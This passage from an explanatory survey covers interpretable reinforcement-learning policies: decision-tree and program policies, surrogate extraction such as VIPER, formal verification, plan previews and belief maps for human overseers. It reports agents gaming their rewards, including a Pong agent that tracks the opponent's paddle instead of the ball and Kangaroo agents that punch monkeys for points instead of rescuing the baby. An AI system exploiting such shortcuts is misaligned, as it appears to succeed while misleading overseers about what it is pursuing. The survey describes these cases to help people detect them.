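The result is 1 if measurement $s_i$ is above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 if it is below. Rounding destroys the gradient, so SYMPOL adjusts the threshold using the slope of the unrounded curve. It handles the choice of measurement in a similar way. The adjustments are approximate, but the policy that acts is an ordinary tree throughout training.

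Earlier methods trained a "soft" tree, which blends its branches, and then converted it into an ordinary tree. On cart-pole, Marton and colleagues found that a soft tree earned the full 500 points but only 128 after conversion. SYMPOL's trees earned 500 and needed no conversion. With redundant branches removed, they averaged about 50 nodes, counting both tests and leaves.

Trees are less stable to train than networks, because a change near the top sends many states down a different path. SYMPOL therefore collects much more experience between updates as training goes on. It also uses a neural network to estimate returns during training, but this network never chooses an action. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that the reinforcement learning algorithm stays the same, so the tree can replace a network in other gradient-based algorithms too.

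### Searching for a program

A readable policy can also be a short program. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies this idea to factory scheduling, where each job must pass through several machines and the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible. At each step, the program chooses one of five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first", rather than assigning work to machines directly. It bases this choice on five summary measures, such as the share of machines that are free.

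A program in this language is either one of the five rules or a statement of the form "if a weighted sum of the measures is above zero, run this program, otherwise run that one". The search starts from a random program and makes several altered versions of it, replacing a branch or a rule in each. It tunes each version's weights by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to pick promising values to try next. It then keeps the best program and repeats.

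One program that the search found uses three of the rules. It gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

where the letters stand for the five measures. Otherwise a second sum decides between the job with the fewest operations remaining and the shortest operation. Suppose that all five measures equal 0.5. The sum is then 0.235, and the job with the most work goes first. If $ST$, which describes how evenly the shortest remaining operations are balanced, rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is positive, so priority switches to the job with the fewest operations left. Like the formula for the hill-climbing car, this rule is easier to compute than to make sense of.

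The programs performed well on the largest benchmark problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines. Their schedules were 1.02 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.06 percent for a neural network choosing among the same five rules. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, however, the programs' schedules were 9.14 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 6.5 percent for the best neural scheduler tested. Hu and colleagues also trained a new program for each problem, so their results do not show how well one program would work on a new set of jobs.

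### The shortcut in Pong

A study of the video game Pong gives a clear example of what an overseer can gain from a readable policy. In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that decide in readable stages. The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects and their positions. The second calculates relations between objects, such as their vertical distance, and a decision tree uses these relations to choose a move. The list of relations is called the "concept bottleneck" because the tree receives no other information.

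The agents played well, winning by an average of 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for human players. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's decision in one game state, they found that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and relying on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's.

This strategy worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames, the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6 percent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

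Delfosse and colleagues then tested the agents in a version of the game where the opponent still played but was invisible. Scores fell to the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary neural-network agents, so the shortcut was not limited to the readable ones. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, had not clearly revealed the shortcut. They marked both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for an agent playing properly.

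Delfosse and colleagues corrected the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in the normal game and could also play against an invisible opponent. Rewarding agents for keeping their paddle level with the ball also stopped them from relying on the opponent.

Watching the agents play would probably not have exposed this problem, because they were winning. In another game, Kangaroo, anyone watching the screen could see that agents were punching monkeys for points instead of climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. Reading the policy has the biggest advantage over watching when an agent behaves well for a bad reason.

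However, Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the relations and then used VIPER to turn it into the tree, so this is not purely an example of a policy that was readable from the start. The tree chose the moves, so reading it revealed their real cause, but only the test with the invisible opponent could show that the networks had the same weakness.

Marton and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a policy that was trained directly rather than copied from another policy. They trained a SYMPOL tree to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task every time, but they could see from its decision rules that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. None of the rules referred to the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree.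 After retraining with random positions, it could find the goal.

Both discoveries depended on inputs that people understand, such as "opponent's paddle" or "lava ahead". A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be just as explicit, but a reader would learn very little from it. Delfosse and colleagues took the object positions from the game's memory, where they are almost error-free. A robot with a camera would need a neural network to find the objects, and that network would remain unreadable.

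### What readability costs

Researchers disagree about how much performance a readable policy gives up. Vos and Verwer conclude that there is no trade-off in small environments, while Hu and colleagues accept that one exists and limit their programs to a depth of four to keep them readable. Polenciuc (2025), in *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found a steep cost in controlling simulated robots that run, hop and walk. The results vary widely from task to task:

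| Task (higher scores are better) | Readable tree | Less readable policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 (network) | Marton and colleagues |
| Grid with a gap in the lava | 0.953 | 0.760 (network) | Marton and colleagues |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −191 (network) | Marton and colleagues |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | 241 (network) | Marton and colleagues |
| Simulated robots, average of nine datasets | 10.7 | 76.8 (1,000 trees combined) | Polenciuc |

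Decision trees suit tasks with clear categories, such as whether there is lava ahead. They suit physical control less well, because each test uses only one measurement, while a good landing depends on height, speed and angle together.

In the broadest comparison, Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 policies to imitate expert neural networks, using linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree and small networks. Running time and program size again served as proxies for simulatability. Fairly readable policies could solve Pong, where the state consists of 20 numbers, but not Seaquest, a submarine game where it consists of 180. The number of values in the state was also the best predictor of how readable a task's policies were.

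A tree best balanced readability and performance in Pong, but a small neural network did so in the spacecraft task. Readability did not always reduce performance. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game, perhaps because a simple policy has less capacity to learn irrelevant detail.

All these policies were imitations, so they show what readable forms can achieve but not how best to train them. The experiments on the ice and the pothole road suggest that direct training could produce better policies of the same size. The Atari results, including those for Pong and Seaquest, rest on only about 400 of the 40,000 policies.

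The choice of inputs may matter as much as the training method. Kohler and colleagues counted Seaquest as solved at 2,000 points. Delfosse and colleagues' agents averaged 2,411 after people removed inputs that seemed irrelevant, and 1,055 when those inputs were left in. The two studies used different set-ups, so their scores are not directly comparable, and 2,411 is still far below the human score of about 20,000. But the Seaquest results do not prove that readable policies cannot play complex games well.

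### Can a reader foresee a long sequence?

A readable rule sometimes lets a person predict how an episode will end without working through every step. One SYMPOL tree drives an underpowered car out of a valley by accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. A reader can foresee that the car, like a swing being pushed, will go higher each time until it gets out. A reader could also predict from the wall-following tree that the agent would get stuck if the goal moved. In both cases the rule was simple and the reader understood the environment well.

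Otherwise the reader has to calculate every step, which is impractical by hand when scheduling 100 jobs on 20 machines involves 2,000 operations. A simulator can calculate the steps, but it can do the same for a neural network, so a readable policy has no advantage in this case.

Software can also check a policy for dangerous actions. Kohler and colleagues describe checking whether a policy would ever push a spacecraft downward when it is close to the ground. When they ran random checks of this kind on small networks, the checks took less time on the more readable ones. Each check covers every state in a chosen range, but only one action at a time. Ruling out a harmful sequence of actions would also require a model of how the environment responds.

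Polenciuc's thesis shows another way a readable policy can be hard to predict. Its trees choose actions from the current state, the time and a target return, the amount of reward the system should still collect. The target falls as the system collects reward. The same robot in the same position may therefore act differently depending on how much reward it has already collected, so a reader who sees only its position cannot tell which branch applies.

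The effect of the target was erratic. In one test with a hopping robot, lowering the initial target from 0.90 to 0.85 cut the score from 113.5 to 58.6, although the tree was the same. With the target fixed at 0.85, scores ranged from 13.6 to 97.8 depending on the random seed. Polenciuc concludes that a simple structure is not enough to make a policy transparent. However, this tree was up to 30 levels deep, far too large for a person to audit, so the test does not show that small trees are equally erratic. It does show that a person who can trace every decision through a tree may still be unable to predict what the system will do.

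Most of these studies judge readability by the size of the policy. Vos and Verwer, Topin and colleagues, and Marton and colleagues all report tree depth or the number of nodes. A single decision is easier to follow in a small tree, but the tree's size does not measure how many steps ahead a person can predict.

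## Explaining a trained policy with a simpler copy

Training a readable policy directly requires finding good behaviour and fitting it into a small tree or program at the same time. Engineers can separate these tasks by first training the best policy they can, usually a neural network, and then fitting a readable surrogate that imitates it. Imitation is easier than learning from rewards because the original policy supplies an action to copy in every state, whereas a reward may arrive late and does not show which action produced it.

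*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known method of this kind. The paper builds on an earlier finding that networks outperform simpler models mainly because networks are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent good behaviour. Its cart-pole results fit this view. VIPER copied a trained network into a decision tree with a single test, and the tree scored 200 out of 200. An older method that trained a tree from rewards scored 104.3 after 200,000 attempts.

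Newer direct methods such as SYMPOL also solve cart-pole, so surrogates have less of an advantage over direct methods than they once did. But a surrogate can also describe an existing policy without changing its training. Software can also check a small tree for dangerous behaviour much faster than it can check a network.

### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER extends DAgger, the imitation algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed as a remedy for compounding errors. It works in rounds:

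1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the original policy, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Look up the original policy's action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
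5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return of the original policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$. The weight is therefore the largest drop in expected return that one wrong action could cause if the original policy chose every action after it.

Running the tree in step 1 reveals the states its own mistakes lead to, and step 2 gives the right action for each. The weights then concentrate the tree's few leaves on the states where a mistake does the most harm. For the leaning pole with 400 steps to go, where the wrong push loses almost all of those steps, the weight is about 399. For an upright pole, the two pushes might have values of 400 and 399, giving a weight of 1. If the recorded data contain both states equally often, the leaning pole appears in the training set about 400 times as often as the upright one.

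Some training algorithms produce a policy but no Q-function. VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability the network gives to each action instead. This assumes that the network's confidence reflects how much is at stake, which may not be true.

In Atari Pong, with the state given as seven numbers, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score. Without the weights, they needed 7,967. A score of 20 out of 21 took 127 nodes with the weights and 3,459 without them. Even 769 nodes are too many for a person to take in, and a tree that controlled a simulated running robot had 9,757. That tree scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. VIPER can keep most of a network's performance, but people cannot always read the resulting tree.

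### The performance bound

Let $J$ be a policy's expected return over $T$ steps, and $\hat{\pi}$ the surrogate. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average weighted error, over the states from all $N$ rounds, of the best-fitting policy of the chosen type. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one round produces a surrogate for which

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge J(\pi) - T\varepsilon_N - \tilde{O}(1)$$

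The surrogate's return falls short of the original's by at most $T$ times the weighted error, plus a remainder that is small with enough rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with $T^2$.

The earlier bound for DAgger was $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate with all mistakes weighted equally and $u$ is the largest loss a single mistake can cause. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, the surrogate errs in 2 percent of states, and the worst possible mistake loses 200 points. The DAgger bound then allows a loss of $200 \times 200 \times 0.02 = 800$ points, which is more than the policy can lose. If all the errors occur in states where a mistake loses at most one point, the weighted error is at most 0.02, and the new bound allows a loss of only 4 points. The new bound also rises to 800 points if all the errors occur in critical states, where a mistake loses 200 points.

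The proof does not cover decision trees. It requires the policy's training error to be a convex function of its parameters, which roughly means the learner cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, and a tree's error is not convex. Bastani and colleagues therefore call the tree version a heuristic. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, credits VIPER with a proven bound for its trees, but the 2018 paper does not prove one.

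### One critical state

Bastani and colleagues also constructed an example in which counting disagreements leads to the wrong choice of surrogate. In a version with concrete numbers, a corridor has squares numbered from −9 to 9, and the system starts at 0 and has 30 steps. At square −8, the action "down" leads through a door to a reward of 30. Square 9, at the right end, gives a reward of 29.5, and square −9 is a dead end with no reward. Under the original policy, the system moves left to square −8 and goes through the door.

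Suppose that only two surrogates are available, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. Each takes ten steps to leave the corridor:

| Surrogate | Steps on which it agrees with the original | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 | 29.5 |

Fidelity, the share of actions on which a surrogate matches the trained policy, can rank a useless surrogate above a much better one. For example, a surrogate might copy every step except the one at a door and lose the entire reward, while another goes the wrong way at almost every step but loses only half a point. The first has a fidelity of 90 percent and the second 10 percent.

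The ranking reverses when we measure how much return each action loses. Walking past the door loses 30 points. Going right from squares 0 to 7 loses nothing, because the original policy could still turn round and reach the door in time. The step from 8 to 9 loses 0.5. These losses add up to exactly the difference in return between each surrogate and the original policy. Bastani and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

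VIPER's weights only approximate this measure, because they use the worst action available in a state rather than the one the surrogate chooses, which may be a harmless mistake. In the formal version of the example, an impossible move, such as "down" where there is no door, ends the episode with nothing, so the worst action loses 30 points in every square from −8 to 8. Always going left then scores an error of 30 and always going right scores 270, so the weights would still favor the useless surrogate. They give the right answer only if the calculation leaves out impossible moves.

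### What software proved about the trees

Proving that a policy never fails requires a mathematical model of the environment as well as the policy. No such model was available for Atari Pong, so Bastani and colleagues wrote a simpler game in which a ball bounces off three walls and the policy moves a paddle along the bottom. VIPER copied a network into a decision tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in test games of 250 steps.

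The ball's motion and the tree both consist of linear pieces, so a failure, in which the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps, could be written as a set of linear inequalities. A program called Z3 then searched for numbers that satisfied them all, and if there were none, the paddle could never miss.

Although the policy had perfect test scores, Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that gives a safer action in the troublesome states or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the policy never loses.

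For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove *stability*, meaning that the pole settles upright rather than just staying above some height. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore made a new tree by copying a classical controller calculated from the equations of motion. Again using an approximation of the physics, they proved that this tree is stable from any starting point where all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero.

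Trees are clearly faster to analyse. One comparison calculated how far the state in Atari Pong could change before the policy's action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

### Surrogates built from Shapley values

Another line of work starts from explanations of single actions. An input's *Shapley value* is its share of the credit for a result. Suppose a policy's output is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and its average is 0 when nothing about the state is known. Knowing only the pole's angle raises the average to 0.8, knowing only its speed of rotation raises it to 0.4, and knowing both raises it to 1. The angle adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 0.7. The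 same calculation gives the speed a value of 0.3, and the two values add up to the full change from 0 to 1.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, turned these local explanations into a rule for the whole policy. Their method, which later papers call SILVER, represents every sampled state by the Shapley values of its measurements. It sorts these lists of values into one cluster per action and looks for points midway between the clusters, where the policy should be undecided. Finally, it looks up the states that produced those points and fits a linear formula to them. For one cart-pole network the result was to push left if

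$$-0.193x - 0.523\dot{x} - \theta - \dot{\theta} + 0.0014 > 0$$

and right otherwise, where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. If the pole leans right while everything else is zero, the sum is negative and the cart moves right, as it should.

The cart-pole rules earned the full 500 points for all three networks that Li and colleagues copied. However, they evaluated the rules by reward, which does not show that the rules choose the same actions as the networks. The method also takes its action labels from the clusters rather than directly from the policy. Since it draws a boundary between every pair of actions, a game with 18 actions would need 153 boundaries.

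A 2025 extension, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, was aimed at larger tasks. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) took a simpler approach. They ran the original policy for 1,000 episodes, recorded every state and action, and fitted a decision tree, a linear formula and a set of logistic formulas to all of these pairs. For Atari games, a neural network first compressed the screen into 16 numbers.

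Qian and colleagues still calculate Shapley values, but only to describe how much each input contributed to the original policy's choices. The values neither select nor weight the training states, so the surrogate would be the same without them. ReShap also uses neither of VIPER's main ideas, since it learns only from states that the original policy visits and counts all mistakes equally. In a spacecraft-landing task, the linear surrogate's errors built up over an episode until the craft crashed.

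Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 numbers have no clear meaning. In Ms. Pac-Man, the game they used to test a tree on 50 people, a typical step checks whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81. Readers can follow such a tree to its action without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The spacecraft trees are easier to understand because they test speeds and angles. But the printed trees stop after three levels, while the reported results come from the full trees.

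### Linear rules, local formulas and pruned trees

VIPER needs access to the original policy throughout training, because each new tree reaches new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method designed to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Its surrogate is a linear formula for each action. Training balances matching the original's action probabilities everywhere with favouring actions that have a high *advantage*, the return an action gains compared with the policy's usual choice. In trading, for example, most decisions hardly affect the profit, so training should give more weight to the few moments when prices move sharply.

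They derive these aims from a lower bound on performance:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2$$

$\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions, and $D$ is the largest total difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any one state. The bound is a very weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor before $D^2$ is 495,000, so moving one percentage point of probability from one action to another in a single state gives $D = 0.02$ and a penalty of 198. If rewards are at most one per step, the largest possible return is only 100. The bound is more useful as a reason to train on both aims together.

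In a trading experiment by Dispoto and colleagues, the original policy combined many decision trees and gave weight to most of its inputs. The surrogate makes only one comparison. It buys if the orders to buy at the best price outnumber the orders to sell, and otherwise sells. A trader can understand and dispute this rule immediately. The researchers note that it is profitable only if trading costs nothing.

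One formula is often too simple for a whole task. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into cells and fits a separate linear formula in each. Each state belongs to the cell whose central point is nearest. The method begins with one cell and adds more where the original policy's *critic*, the network that estimates Q-values, predicts a poor return for the formula's action.

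A policy with three cells was enough to drive the underpowered car out of its valley. In the middle cell the force is $-1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$, where $x$ is position and $v$ is velocity. For a car at rest at $x = -0.573$, the force is about −0.51, which pushes it left and up the slope behind it. When the car returns to this position at a velocity of 0.03, the force is about 0.69, which pushes it right. In the last cell the force is 1.

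Using the critic kept the number of cells down. In the spacecraft task, Deproost and colleagues needed 56 formulas on average, compared with 152 when they placed new cells at random, though the return was slightly lower (154.8 against 160.8). The surrogate for a two-legged walking robot needed 117 formulas over 24 measurements, too many for anyone to keep in mind, and scored 226, compared with 313 for the original policy. The method looks for low predicted returns rather than large losses compared with the original, so it may add unnecessary cells in states where every action is bad and the surrogate is already doing as well as it can.

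Ringer and Tokic begin with a tree of up to 1,024 leaves and cut it down. Their most successful procedure removes the parts the policy uses least, runs the smaller tree, and restores a part if the reward drops too far. It records each accepted cut and its effect on the reward for a reviewer to see. In a spacecraft task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 and one with 32 leaves scored 206.4, but one with 126 leaves scored only 163.5.

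Rarely used branches may be the ones that handle emergencies. The reward check protects them only if an emergency occurs during the test episodes. Because the check measures reward, a cut can also pass it even if the tree no longer acts as the original policy would.

### Letting the surrogate act, or only reading it

Whether that last problem matters depends on which policy controls the system. If the surrogate does, a proof about it holds for the deployed system as long as the model of the environment is accurate. The original policy was used only to train the surrogate, so any remaining disagreement between them is not in itself a safety problem. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to teams of agents, measures how well its trees perform because "our goal is to deploy these policies, not the expert ones". Rudin's objection to explanations that differ from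 the model does not apply to a surrogate used this way.

A good replacement may need to differ from the network it copies. Garrido-Merchán copied networks into short logic programs, then edited the programs and kept only the edits that raised the exact return. Each of these edits makes the program a better controller but a less accurate description of the network. In all 15 runs in a small world with two rooms, a key and a door, the edited programs outperformed networks whose training had stopped early.

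If the original policy goes on acting, a proof about the surrogate does not apply to it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to bridge this gap for teams of simulated drones. They copied the drones' networks into trees that chose the same action in 97.9 percent of test cases, and calculated a collision probability of 0.3 percent for the trees, below their limit of 1 percent. Their bound for the original networks adds the chance of a disagreement at each of the 200 steps:

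$$p_{\text{original}} \le 0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 = 4.203$$

A probability can never exceed 1, so we can't learn anything about the networks from the bound. It would stay below the 1 percent limit only if the trees disagreed with the networks no more than about once in 28,600 decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2 percent of episodes. This is useful evidence that the networks are safe, but it comes from testing, not from the proof.

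People usually keep the original policy because it performs better than the surrogate. A surrogate that earns less reward must choose different actions in at least some states, and some of those differences matter because they lower the reward. The walking robot's formulas, for instance, cannot fully explain a policy that scores 87 points more. A surrogate is therefore least reliable as an explanation in many of the tasks where people would most want one.

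The surrogate can still suggest what to test in the original policy. When software finds a failure in the surrogate, engineers can start the original from the same state and see whether it fails too. If the software finds no failure, they still know nothing for certain about the original. In the simplified Pong game, the network did not share the failure that Z3 found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other failures.

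## Showing the overseer the likely course of action

A surrogate for a whole policy has to cover every situation the system might meet, but an overseer usually faces one at a time. An analyst with a minute to decide whether a security system may disconnect a server needs to know what the system will do next on that network. A plan preview shows the analyst only those next actions, without the rule used to choose them.

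An explanation is easier to make accurate when it covers fewer situations. The walking robot's surrogate needed 117 formulas because it had to describe every posture, whereas a preview of the next few steps only has to describe the postures the robot can reach in those steps. Mern and colleagues make a similar point about LIME, a popular method that makes many slight changes to an input, records the model's responses and fits a linear formula to them. In a control task, many of the altered inputs are states the system will never reach, so fitting them wastes part of the formula's limited capacity.

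### Local policy trees

Mern and colleagues' own method produces a *local policy tree*, which looks like a decision tree but has actions instead of tests at its nodes. Each path down the tree is a sequence of actions that the system may take, starting with the one it would take now. A program builds the tree by simulation:

1. Make many copies of the present state, for example 1,000, and look up the original policy's action. This action is the root of the tree.
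2. Simulate one step for every copy. If the environment is partly random, the copies end up in different states.
3. Look up the original policy's action in each new state, and put copies with the same action in the same group.
4. Limit the number of groups. The program first tries a single group, which takes the most common action, and calculates how much value this would lose:

$$\delta = \sum_i \left[\max_{a} Q(s_i,a) - Q(s_i,a_{\text{group}})\right]$$

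If $\delta$ is above a chosen threshold, the program tries two groups, then three, up to a fixed maximum.

5. Turn each group into a node and repeat from step 2, until a group has too few copies or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

Each node also shows the share of copies that reached it, which estimates its probability, along with the expected return and some typical states.

Limits on the tree's size can hide actions that the original policy might take. Suppose a security system begins by scanning part of a network. In 1,000 simulations, the original policy would then scan again 700 times, clean a workstation 270 times and disconnect a server 30 times. If the tree may have only two branches, the program reassigns the last 30 simulations to whichever remaining action loses less value, perhaps cleaning. The analyst reads "scan again, 70 percent; clean a workstation, 30 percent" and does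 not learn that the original policy might disconnect a server. The value threshold gives some protection, because an action is more likely to get its own branch if replacing it would lose a lot of value. But the program calculates that loss from the system's own Q-values, which may not include what the analyst cares about.

The minimum group size also removes detail. In the main experiments it was 250 copies out of 1,000 or 2,000. With 1,000 copies, a branch that occurs in less than a quarter of the simulations stops after its first action. This avoids conclusions based on a few simulations, but an overseer looking for rare harm may need those branches.

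### How much performance the trees keep

Mern and colleagues tested the trees by letting them choose the actions. One task was to decide the order in which cities start vaccination during an epidemic. The original neural network scored −149.8 on average, where a score closer to zero is better. The trees scored −152.2, which is 1.6 percent worse, while a LIME surrogate scored −184.2, which is 23 percent worse. One tree also showed that the policy started with cities where more people were still susceptible, rather than with the most heavily infected ones, so that the vaccine had time to work.

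In a second task, the agent had to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding traps. In the standard version, each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and was otherwise random. The tree chose actions until one of its branches ended, and then the original policy finished the episode.

| Version of the grid task | Change in return | Average branch length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (maximum depth 10) | −4.4% | 4.2 steps |
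| Maximum depth 5 | −2.9% | 3.5 steps |
| Maximum depth 3 | −1.3% | 2.0 steps |
| Intended move with probability 0.7 | −8.0% | 4.4 steps |
| No randomness | 0.0% | 4.0 steps |

Performance fell further when the tree was in control for longer. The trees matched the original policy perfectly when nothing was random, and Mern and colleagues conclude that the trees suit tasks with little randomness. The figure for a probability of 0.7 is uncertain, with a standard error of 4 points. The forecasts were also short, averaging 4.0 steps without randomness. In that case all copies stay together and a branch can end only when the episode does or at the depth limit of ten, so the short average suggests that the goal was usually close.

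All these scores measure return, not how often the original policy's actions match the forecast. As with surrogates for whole policies, a tree can earn almost the same return as the original policy while choosing different actions. An overseer would also want to know whether branches marked 70 percent occur about 70 percent of the time.

### A forecast or a commitment

Mern and colleagues guarantee that the system will follow one of the tree's branches, but only if the tree constrains its actions. At each step, the constrained system takes whichever action the original policy rates highest among those that follow the current node. If the original policy acts freely, the tree is a forecast, and the system may depart from it at any step.

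A binding tree gives an overseer something definite to approve because it lists every sequence of actions the system can take before it reaches the end of a branch and needs a new tree. The tree limits the system's actions but doesn't guarantee their results, and the limits hold even when something unexpected happens. In the hypothetical case above, the system could not disconnect the server at its second step even if a new attack made that the only remedy.

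Building a tree requires a simulator that can start from the present state and produce realistic next states. Engineers may have one for a factory schedule, but a human attacker on a computer network is much harder to simulate. Mern and colleagues used a simulated attacker in their security task. The resulting tree was easy to read. It showed that the system mostly kept scanning one part of the network and cleaned a workstation only after detecting malware. None of the experiments had human participants, so it is unknown whether such a tree helps a real analyst.

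### What a system will do and what it aims at

A forecast can show what will happen without showing which results the system intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. By the paper's definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

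An overseer who wants to save Alice's car needs only the forecast of the fire. Knowing Bob's aim helps the overseer choose an intervention. Moving the car would protect it but would not stop the fire, whereas cancelling the insurance would remove Bob's reason to start it.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) ask the narrower question of which future states account for the value that a reinforcement learning system assigns to an action. They record these states in a *belief map*, $H(s,a)$. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the map gives the expected number of times the system will visit each later state and take each possible action there, with later visits discounted.

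The map develops alongside the Q-values. After each step, ordinary Q-learning makes the update

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a^*) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r_t$ is the reward and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Yau and colleagues add the matching update

$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\mathbb{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,H(s_{t+1},a^*) - H(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

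in which a table with a 1 for the current state and action, and 0 everywhere else, replaces the reward.

Suppose a taxi drives east from square A to square B, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The map for driving east from A is still empty, but the map for the best action at B already has 0.5 for picking up the passenger at the next corner. After one update, the map for driving east from A contains 0.1 for that move and 0.05 for the pickup. Over many trips, these values approach the expected numbers of visits.

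If $Q$ and $H$ both start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and summing the results gives exactly the Q-value. Yau and colleagues prove this by induction, showing that the equality holds at the start and that every update preserves it. The proof covers systems that store their values in a table, but not neural networks, which start from random values. In the experiments, the maps still worked reasonably well for networks. The method suits small problems best, because each map needs an entry for every state and action.

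A belief map shows what the system expects to happen, which may differ from what it does. In cart-pole, Yau and colleagues divided the measurements into 162 coarse states. From a given starting point, the cart and pole always followed the same path, but the belief map spread over many possible futures because the system could not distinguish starting points within the same coarse state. An overseer who wanted to know where the cart would go should have relied on the simulation. The belief map was useful in blackjack, where it showed that a poorly trained system stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated how often it would go over 21.

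### What the values cannot reveal

Yau and colleagues argue that belief maps must be recorded during training because nobody can recover them from the values afterwards. In their proof, a system first goes up or down, then chooses between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Both paths are worth 2 if the system chooses well, so the value of the starting state is 2 whichever path it will take, and nobody can infer the path from that value.

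The theorem applies only to tasks with more than one optimal policy, and the example depends on a tie. If the best reward after going up were 3, the Q-values would show that the system goes up. Even with the tie, someone who has all the Q-values and knows where each action leads can work out the path after the first move, since 2 is better than 1.

The theorem also does not rule out simulating a known policy. Anyone with the policy, its tie-breaking rule and an accurate simulator can run it and see what it does. However, simulation may not recover the expectations behind the values. If the system learned in one environment and now acts in another, simulating the new environment shows what it will do there, but its values still reflect the old one.

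Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, show how much an investigator can learn after training from a policy and a model of the environment. They compare the policy's probability of reaching an event, $P_\pi$, with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve:

$$\rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

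Suppose a car could have kept the risk of hitting a pedestrian to 5 percent or raised it to 85 percent, and its policy gave a risk of 77 percent. Then $\rho$ is 0.9, which counts as evidence that the policy was acting towards the collision. If the highest and lowest possible risks are close together, the car had little influence and the result means little. The measure also cannot distinguish aims from side effects. If the fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, Bob would score 1 for destroying it, just as he would for collecting the insurance.

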